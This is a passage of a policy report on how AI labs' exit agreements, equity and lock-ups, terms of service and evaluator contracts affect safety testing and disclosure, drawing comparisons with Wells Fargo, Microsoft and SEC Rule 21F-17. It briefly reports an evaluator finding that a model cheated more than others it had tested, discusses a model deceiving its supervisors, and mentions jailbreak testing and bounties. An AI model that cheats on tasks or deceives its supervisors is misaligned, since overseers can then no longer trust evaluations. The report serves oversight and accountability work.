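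AIWI campaigns on this issue and does not say how many people it interviewed or give any percentages. People who distrust their employer are also probably more willing to talk to it. Still, staff have had little chance to compare their terms with other labs'. In answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public *Raising Concerns Policy*, while Anthropic and xAI reported policies that were not public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was going to publish its policy. It also said that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaint. An employee might reasonably hesitate to ask that team what her contract allows.

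It is hard to predict how much lab staff fear a clause, because their money could make them either less or more afraid. They can afford a lawyer, which might help, since good information reduced the effect of invalid terms on both tenants and workers. But a lawyer can only advise on what a court would probably decide, not on whether the company will sue or leave someone out of the next share sale. Lab staff also have far more to lose than the recruiters, who risked trouble over a job that paid for one hour. Someone leaving OpenAI in 2024 could have had most of her savings at stake.

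Clauses against criticism may deter people more than non-competes do. Many recruiters obeyed the non-compete even though it meant giving up paid work. A researcher who obeys a non-disparagement clause usually gives up no income, so even a small fear may be enough to keep her quiet. But people who believe a technology may be catastrophic have motives to speak that recruiters lack. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Liguori signed and then ignored the clause. Fear of the clause is also only one cause of silence. Many people whom OpenAI released from the clause still said nothing, for the ordinary reasons Jacob Hilton gave.

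Labs are small compared with the workforces in these studies, which matters most for the last item on the list. Suppose each person who knows about a badly run safety test has a 30% chance of speaking publicly without a clause and a 15% chance with one, which is about the reduction the hidden non-compete caused. If 30 people know about the test and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is over 99% either way. If only three know, the clause lowers that chance from 66% to 39%. So an unenforced clause probably does a good deal to hide something only a small team knows, but little once the whole company knows it.

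### Data that would settle it

Existing records on labs are too thin to show how often a clause has kept someone quiet. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders who raised concerns, a count that by design excludes people who never did. AIWI and Coventry University have also opened an anonymous survey of staff at six labs about barriers to speaking up and disclosure channels. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether people with stricter contracts are less likely to speak up.

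OpenAI has records of who signed its old exit agreement, who did not, and when it released each signer. A researcher with those records could count public statements about the company before and after May 2024 and compare the people it released with those who had never signed. The comparison would be imperfect because the release coincided with a scandal that gave both groups more to talk about.

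A lab that has decided to release its former staff could run a better test by copying the last stage of the recruiter experiment. In that stage, the firm released randomly chosen workers from their non-competes early, and those workers were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor. The lab could send its release letters in random order over three months and count the articles, interviews and posts about the lab by people who had received a letter and people who were still waiting. Few former employees say anything in public in a given month, so the count would detect only a large effect. The lab would also need to survey both groups anonymously, asking whether they had wanted to say something about the lab and what had stopped them.

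## Pay, equity and bonus terms that reward speed over caution

A lab's pay terms can discourage caution without forbidding anything. They can encourage an engineer to skip a test or keep quiet about a bad result, even though no share plan requires either, and she can do so without breaking any promise in her contract. Pay terms also affect people who have never read their contracts closely, because most employees know roughly what their shares are worth and when they can sell them.

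The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in a 1975 article, which he later updated as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). Kerr argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often at the expense of everything else. Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, summarises one of his examples. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, so wanting to go home gave them a reason to win it. In Vietnam, they went home when their tour of duty ended, which gave them a reason to stay alive until then.

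Kerr thought organisations make this mistake partly because they reward what they can see and count. This is a particular problem for safety work, because launch dates, revenue and users are easy to count, but nobody can count the accidents a careful team prevented. By most measures, an engineer who delays a model for a month and finds nothing wrong has cost the company money.

But an inconsistent reward isn't always a mistake. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may sensibly pay for one while encouraging the other in different ways. A lab that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer has two such goals, so it can defend paying for progress if it has another effective way to encourage caution.

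### Pay for staying

Vesting schedules reward employees for staying. A typical grant vests over about four years, often after a "cliff" of six or twelve months in which nothing vests. Someone who sees something alarming in her fourth month therefore has a reason to wait before resigning over it. Jacob Coxon nevertheless left Anthropic after four months.

New staff who are dismissed before the cliff receive no equity, so the cliff also discourages them from annoying their managers. OpenAI shortened its cliff from a year to six months in 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported in December of that year that the company had abolished it. The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. OpenAI was competing hard for recruits and presumably had product and research risks in mind, but the change also protects new hires who object to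 a launch, so it may incidentally have done some good for safety.

Retention grants are extra awards for people whom a company fears losing. In August 2025, just before OpenAI launched GPT-5, The Verge reported that the company was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, worth millions of dollars for some. OpenAI would pay the bonuses in instalments over two years. Such a grant makes resigning in protest more expensive for the people who know most about the models, although it doesn't pay anyone to launch a model early.

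Anthropic has added a retention term under which employees lose a special class of shares if they join a competitor, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Staff other than the founders receive these shares, which Anthropic says carry no economic rights and can vote only on certain limited matters, so losing them costs a departing employee hardly anything.

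No public evidence shows that anyone at a lab approved a model, or kept quiet about one, to protect unvested equity or a retention grant.

### Pay that depends on the price on a particular day

In a tender offer, staff gain most if they are eligible to sell and the lab's valuation is high on the day of the sale. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to press reports. OpenAI's sale that October totalled $6.6 billion and was open to people who had held their equity for at least two years. Investors value a lab partly on its recent growth and the models it is expected to release, so a delay or a damaging disclosure shortly before a sale would cost many colleagues money at once. But someone who has just sold $2 million of shares can more easily afford to resign or publish a criticism. Regular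 sales may therefore make staff more independent than a single large sale that everybody is waiting for.

Anthropic's employees no longer depend on tender offers, because the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. They instead face a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling their shares. Companies and their banks use lock-ups to stop insiders from selling too many shares at once after a listing.

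Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Between 15 December and 2 February, there are four more releases of 303 to 353 million shares each, from various holders. Another 1.7 billion shares become available two trading days after the company publishes its annual results. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders may have to wait up to a year.

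Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections has 50,000 locked shares, worth about $4.4 million at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. If Anthropic announced a long delay to its next model and the price fell by 10%, she would lose $438,000, but she would lose nothing if she had already sold the shares. The loss is more than $405,000, the top base salary the company advertised for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

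The lock-up therefore gives her a reason to prevent any accident that would become public before the spring, but also a reason to hope that nobody announces a delay or an alarming test result before then. These motives conflict when the best way to prevent an accident is to announce a delay.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that executives respond to such dates. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto, Groen-Xu and Wang, 2018) found that companies released about 20% more discretionary news in months when their chief executive's equity was due to vest, and that the news temporarily raised the share price. The study didn't examine safety. No published work connects a tender offer or a lock-up date with a safety decision at an AI lab, and Anthropic has been listed for only a little over two weeks.

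### Giving the shares away

An employee who plans to give her shares away seems to have less reason to care about their price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. OpenAI, by contrast, did not let Beth Barnes donate her units after she left.

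The programme reduces the personal reward but strengthens the link between charitable giving and the share price. If the researcher pledges 10,000 shares and Anthropic adds 30,000, her chosen charities stand to receive about $3.5 million at the November price. A 10% fall would cost them $350,000, four times the loss on her shares alone. Someone who wants to pay for malaria treatment could be as reluctant to see a launch delayed as someone who wants the money for themselves, and might feel more justified in that reluctance.

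The value of Anthropic's charitable fund also depends on the company's value. The company gave the fund 5% of its shares, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes calculated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares together lost about $12 billion in value over the stock's first three trading days. Shareholders bear the cost of the matching shares. Weinberg noted in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this cost had already appeared as an expense in figures the company gave to prospective investors.

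The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their personal equity. In its filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not binding. None of this is evidence that a donation rule has affected a decision about a model.

### What Anthropic pays its leaders for

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, received $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, and its president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.4 million. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Reuters' report on the filing for these figures. Anthropic doubled both salaries to $1.4 million in July 2026. The board also promised each of them more stock units, some conditional on staying with the company and some tied to the listing.

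The units tied to the listing are the clearest documented case of a lab paying its leaders for something that a safety problem could have delayed. A serious incident in October, or a decision to stop training for six months, might have postponed the listing. But these awards are probably too small to matter much. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83, that is nearly $20 billion, so Amodei's pay for 2025 was less than a thousandth of his stake. Even the fifth that he hasn't pledged to charity is worth about $4 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which adds pressure from outside the pay plan.

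Neither reported condition on the new stock units concerns safety. The listing awards might affect decisions about models, but nobody has reported that Anthropic released a model early or shortened a test to protect its listing.

Labs publish little about how they set bonuses for ordinary staff. Bonus criteria reward whatever a manager has to report at the end of the period. If a team's bonus depends on shipping by the end of June, testing that delays the release past that date costs its members money. Testers can resist pressure to hurry more easily if the bonus also depends on finishing an agreed set of tests, because they can cite that requirement.

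Anthropic has tried to deal with the problem through hiring. It reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off people who want only money, but it is easy to prepare for. Fore also reported that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

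### Wells Fargo

The best-documented conflict between a company's written values and its targets is at Wells Fargo, an American bank. It told staff in a booklet, *The Vision & Values of Wells Fargo*, that it wanted to satisfy customers' financial needs and help them succeed financially. Meanwhile, its branches pursued "cross-selling", which meant getting each household to hold more of the bank's products, with a goal of eight. John Stumpf, the chief executive, wrote in the 2010 annual report that the bank chose eight because it rhymed with "great".

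Managers turned that goal into sales targets for branches and individuals, and ranked branches against each other. Some regional leaders called the targets the "50/50 plan" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Staff who missed their targets could lose bonuses, promotions or their jobs. Some broke the bank's rules by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for and moving customers' money between accounts so that the new ones looked active.

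In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years for improper sales practices. Consultants first identified about two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. In 2017 a review of a longer period raised the figure to about 3.5 million.

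The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, published in April 2017, that described warnings going back more than a decade. In 2004 an internal investigator wrote that cases of staff cheating on sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt that they couldn't meet the targets honestly and feared for their jobs. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets, but the bank kept them for another twelve years.

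HR staff dealt with the dismissals, complaints, training and incentive plans, so their records contained most of the evidence, but according to the directors, HR made no coordinated effort to put it together. In the cases that reached them, the bank's lawyers concentrated on costs they could estimate, such as fines and damages. They expected these to be modest and didn't see that the cases pointed to a fault in the whole system. Both departments were doing their ordinary jobs, like the HR officer and the lawyer who each check one part of an exit agreement.

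The board began to treat sales practices as a notable risk in 2014, after the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in branches. Management played down the problem in its briefings. After a presentation in May 2015, directors believed the number of dismissals was in the low hundreds, and they learned the full figure only when the settlement was announced in 2016.

The directors blamed the sales culture and the system for judging performance, and said aggressive managers had made both worse. They also blamed a structure that let Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the branch network, resist outside scrutiny while HR, legal and risk staff deferred to her. They found that Stumpf had been too slow to see the sales model as the cause. The board came out of its own investigation fairly well, but the directors published enough detail for readers to judge the board's part too.

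They also found that employees who had cheated mostly blamed pressure from managers and saw incentive pay as a lesser cause. Someone who read only the bonus plan would have missed the threat of dismissal behind it. Similarly, an AI lab could remove every launch date from its bonus criteria and still have managers who treat a delay as a failure.

The comparison with Wells Fargo has limits. Opening a false account is plainly dishonest, while deciding that a model has had enough testing is a matter of judgement. A skilled researcher can also find another job more easily than a bank teller, so the threat of dismissal is weaker. Finally, Wells Fargo's misconduct consisted of thousands of offences that could be counted, whereas a lab might get no warning before a serious accident.

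### Microsoft's attempt to pay for security

In May 2024 Microsoft tried to use pay to reinforce a priority, announcing that part of what its senior leaders earned would depend on security. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff that month to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Earlier in the spring, a federal review board had concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read the emails of senior US officials through its systems. The board also called the company's security culture inadequate.

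Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that, from July, one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus would depend only on their cybersecurity work. The board's compensation committee would assess that work using its own judgement rather than a formula.

Security would have determined little more than 1% of Nadella's pay for the year to June 2024, assuming that individual performance determined 30% of his bonus and security a third of that portion. Under the usual rules, his bonus would have been about $10.7 million, so security would have determined just over $1 million of it. His total pay was about $79 million, most of it in stock whose value depends on Microsoft's performance as a whole.

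Nadella asked the committee to take the security failures into account, and it cut his bonus for that year by about half, to $5.2 million. This was a larger cut than would have been possible under the new rule, which took effect the day after that year ended. His total pay still rose by more than 60% because of his stock awards.

Security problems continued in July 2025, when attackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software that the company's first fix hadn't fully closed. The victims included the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. No published evidence shows that the pay rule improved security, but the attacks don't show that it failed, since the software was old and the rule had been in force for only a year. Microsoft also moved many engineers to security work and made security part of every employee's performance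 review, so the effect of executive bonuses would be hard to isolate.

*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter that responds to Kerr, warns companies against relying on incentive pay alone to get the behaviour they want. Microsoft's combination of measures fits that advice. A lab that copied only the bonus would also have to decide how to score safety. If it counted reported incidents, it would give its leaders a financial reason to discourage reports. A judgement by the board avoids that problem but depends on what the directors hear, and Wells Fargo's directors heard too little.

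### Whether owning shares makes staff careful

Companies often argue that equity makes employees care about the firm's long-term reputation. If an AI lab caused a scandal, it could lose customers and attract regulators, and employees who own shares would lose money. The argument is sound for harms that customers notice quickly and can trace to the company, such as a leak of private data. Long vesting schedules and lock-ups strengthen it because they stop employees from selling before the consequences appear.

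The argument is much weaker for very large harms, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. A hypothetical lab worth $1 trillion can launch a model now or test it for three more months. Launching now adds 5% to the company's value, but brings a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. These figures are invented and leave out whatever the public would gain from having the model sooner.

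| | Gain from launching now | Expected loss from an accident | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with $2 million in shares | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 gain |
| All shareholders | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion gain |
| Everyone else | None counted | $100 billion | $100 billion loss |

The researcher and her fellow shareholders do better by launching, even though the launch is expected to do more harm than good overall. Her equity gives her a financial reason to consider the $10 billion shareholders might lose, but not the $100 billion other people might lose. Courts could order the company to pay for the damage, but they couldn't collect more than the company had.

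Lab employees have other reasons to be careful. They face the same danger from a catastrophe as everyone else, and many joined because they feared one. Anthropic also intends the trustees who elect a majority of its directors to have no financial interest in the company. A longer lock-up would not close the gap in the table, because the share price can't fall below zero however long the researcher has to hold her shares.

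## Standard terms that restrict outside safety testers

Outside testers also work under documents that the lab's lawyers wrote, though they can usually report a danger in a model without losing money on the lab's shares. Someone who opens an ordinary account accepts terms of service, and an invited evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots" and increase transparency about risks. How well the assessments do this depends partly on what these documents let testers try and then publish.

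### Terms of service that ban the test

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The rule is meant to stop people who want to misuse a model, for example to write malware. But it applies equally to safety testers, who have to try to jailbreak a model to find out whether its safeguards work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. The terms let companies close a researcher's account or take legal action against her. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but it describes an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had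 a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It didn't refund suspended subscriptions, and such losses could soon reach hundreds of dollars.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier sections has left her lab for a university and is testing whether a model will help with a dangerous experiment. If the company suspends her account in the third week, she loses that study and any other work that depends on the same model. She may also worry about being sued under two American laws, one on unauthorised access to computers and the other on getting round technical protections. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI responded by accusing the newspaper of hacking its model.

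According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded to the terms by choosing safer topics, such as text instead of images, or by sharing results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who were campaigning for a change. All of them had chosen to do safety research, so the discussions left out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

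Some companies already had a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow set rules. Most covered only conventional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could withhold protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

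The 2024 proposal asked companies for two promises. The first was not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed the company's disclosure rules, which usually require a researcher to report a flaw and wait about 90 days before publishing it. The company would no longer be the only judge of good faith. The second was to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts. Companies could do this by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeals process.

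An attacker could claim to be doing research. The proposal handles this well in lawsuits, because a court can look back at what the person did and deny protection to someone who used the model to cause harm or never reported the flaw. Suspensions are harder because a company may have to act within hours, before it can know whether the user will report anything. Approving researchers in advance helps, but it favours people at well-known institutions, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that companies might choose partners who exclude the companies' critics.

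OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained unclear. Labs have since paid people to attack their models. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its safeguards against biological misuse, but participants had to sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings. These programmes usefully authorise selected people to test models, but they don't replace a general right to test a public model and describe the results.

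### The FrontierMath contract

A contract can also stop outsiders from revealing who pays for a test. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write its hundreds of original problems, and the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark.

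In January 2025, a LessWrong user complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing that role until around the time of the o3 launch. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing funding, but it had not told them systematically or named the lab. People who read about the benchmark in its first six weeks also didn't know OpenAI was involved.

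The contract also kept Epoch from revealing that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Training a model on a test's answers can produce a high score that is a poor measure of the model's ability. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. The secrecy terms were in writing, but the mathematicians' main protection against misuse of their work was a verbal promise that most of them had never heard of.

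No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke that promise. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The secrecy probably hurt OpenAI too, because people who learned of its funding and access only afterwards had reason to doubt a score that may have been genuine.

Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors as early as possible, and should have refused to sign without it. Nobody has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI specifically asked for this secrecy or used its normal wording for suppliers. Companies often keep suppliers' names confidential before a launch. OpenAI could reasonably want to hide an unreleased model, but Epoch could have named its funder without mentioning o3.

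### What invited evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators who test a model before its release need the lab's cooperation, so they have less room to refuse its terms. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review would only protect confidential information, and METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review.

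The published report supports that account. In it, METR says it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. A communications department protecting the company's image would presumably have removed that sentence. But the contract still let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the understanding, like Google's assurance to its staff, relied on the people who had made it to keep it. METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

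Evaluators had also objected that their access was too limited and came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the finished model could not have caught failures such as that summer's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a lab uses internally long before releasing them to the public.

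Both labs announced closer arrangements that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It had also signed a White House accord on outside auditors and evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, introduced pilots with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

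| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records |
| Confidentiality | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, plus a special rule for staff conversations |
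| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within the preset categories | OpenAI sees the report first and can request it | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the details of Anthropic's redaction terms. As written, these terms are the best of the three sets because METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

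Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It isn't taking any payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilots but pointed out that Altman had promised employee-level access in September. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. Limiting access can do more damage than redacting a report, because an evaluator can tell readers that the lab removed a paragraph but can't describe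 a problem in records it never saw.

More seriously, Transluce's contract bars it from publishing any results about models that are for internal use only, and at least one of the models it will examine is in that category. If the most alarming behaviour appears in such a model, Transluce can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public. OpenAI has a real interest in hiding what an unreleased product can do. But the ban also covers a finding that the model deceives its supervisors, and Transluce could describe much of that without revealing anything a competitor could use.

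Under a special rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents one employee's mistake from being published as fact. But if an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test and no document records it, publication depends on OpenAI confirming a criticism of itself. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

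OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a flaw that attackers could use, but a finding that bears on whether to release a model may be of little use after the release.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public test so far of how redaction works in practice. It assesses how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the speedup is due to AI doing the research. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

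Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

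Readers still learned a good deal. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures behind it:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
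| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

An outsider can therefore see that the benchmark evidence suggests a figure near two, though some reasonable methods find almost no acceleration. She can't tell whether the hidden evidence should make her more or less confident. She has even less evidence to check METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

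The redactions are a bigger loss because the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they have to take METR's reading on trust. Much of the public probably saw only the headline finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised it as development going "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

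The redaction right in this case was also broader than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR wrote that the company could remove "any non-public information", not just material in a few preset categories. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. It is unclear how much of this evidence Anthropic could have removed under the new terms.

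Even the broad right did not stop METR from criticising the company. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it made a similar criticism of the August report. The public version of that report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

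Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound further from its early warning threshold than it privately thought it might be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Readers could not have learned this from the public report alone, but Anthropic had shown METR the private version and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion.

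### Wording that would protect both interests

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious users, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and, in May, tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets needs security strong enough to protect them.

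Confidentiality can also help evaluators learn more. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents during the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, and it might have shared less if METR could have published every detail. METR defended the lab's right to check reports for trade secrets.

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is partly a safety argument, because a method that speeds up one lab's research could speed up everyone's. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors, and the same reasoning could justify removing almost any good evidence about the speed of progress. A narrower rule would distinguish how a lab got faster from how much faster it got. A competitor can copy a training method but gains much less from learning a percentage, although even that may help it decide which approaches to try.

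The following clauses are invented, but a lab could add something like them to its standard evaluator agreement:

- "The Company may require removal only of text that would reveal training methods, model architecture, an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard, personal or customer data, or legal advice."
- "The Company may not require any change to the Evaluator's conclusions or its stated confidence in them, and the Evaluator may describe in general terms what the Company removed."
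- "The existence of this Agreement, the source of funding and the extent of the Company's and the Evaluator's access are not confidential."
- "The Company has 14 days to request removals, and may delay publication of an unrepaired weakness for no more than 90 days."

The second clause would turn METR's informal understanding with OpenAI into a right. The third would have let Epoch tell its mathematicians who was paying and who could see their work. Neither would force a lab to reveal a training method. Transluce would also need the same limited list of removals in place of its ban on results about internal-only models.

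The lab and the tester would still disagree about some sentences, because a conclusion can occasionally reveal the method behind it. OpenAI lets Transluce take such disputes to the foundation's safety committee. This is better than leaving them to a communications department, but the committee belongs to the organisation being examined. An outside expert who had signed the same NDA could read the disputed passage and decide instead.

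Terms of service need only a short exception stating that good-faith safety testing under the company's disclosure rules is not a breach. The company could still suspend an account immediately if it suspected an attack, but it would have to restore the account if an independent reviewer found that the user had been testing the model and had followed the rules.

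## Laws that forbid or void silencing clauses

Some laws void silencing clauses in a lab's contracts, so a court would treat them as if they weren't there. Others forbid the lab to use such clauses, and a regulator can punish it for the wording alone. A ban does more for employees, because a void clause can stay in the contract, where most people who read it will assume it binds them.

### Rule 21F-17

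The best-developed ban is Rule 21F-17, which the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brought into force in August 2011. "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report, or threatening to, counts as impeding it. The rule makes an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients.

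The SEC first applied the rule to the wording of a confidentiality agreement in 2015. KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had made witnesses in some internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" (quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *SEC Restricts Ability of Companies to Silence Employees Interviewed in Internal Investigations*). Witnesses who broke the promise could lose their jobs. The SEC acknowledged in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) that it knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting a violation. It penalised KBR anyway, because the agreement might have discouraged witnesses from trying.

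By September 2023 the SEC had brought nearly twenty more cases under the rule. These are some of the main ones:

| Year | Company | What the document required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR | Witnesses needed the legal department's approval to discuss an internal investigation | $130,000 |
| 2021 | Guggenheim Securities | Staff needed approval before contacting a regulator | $208,912 |
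| 2023 | Monolith Resources | Departing staff gave up any whistleblower award | $225,000 |
| 2023 | CBRE | Departing staff declared that they had filed no complaint against the company | $375,000 |
| 2023 | D. E. Shaw | Staff promised secrecy with no exception for voluntary reports, and some leavers declared that they had filed no complaint | $10 million |
| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Clients who accepted certain settlements could answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |
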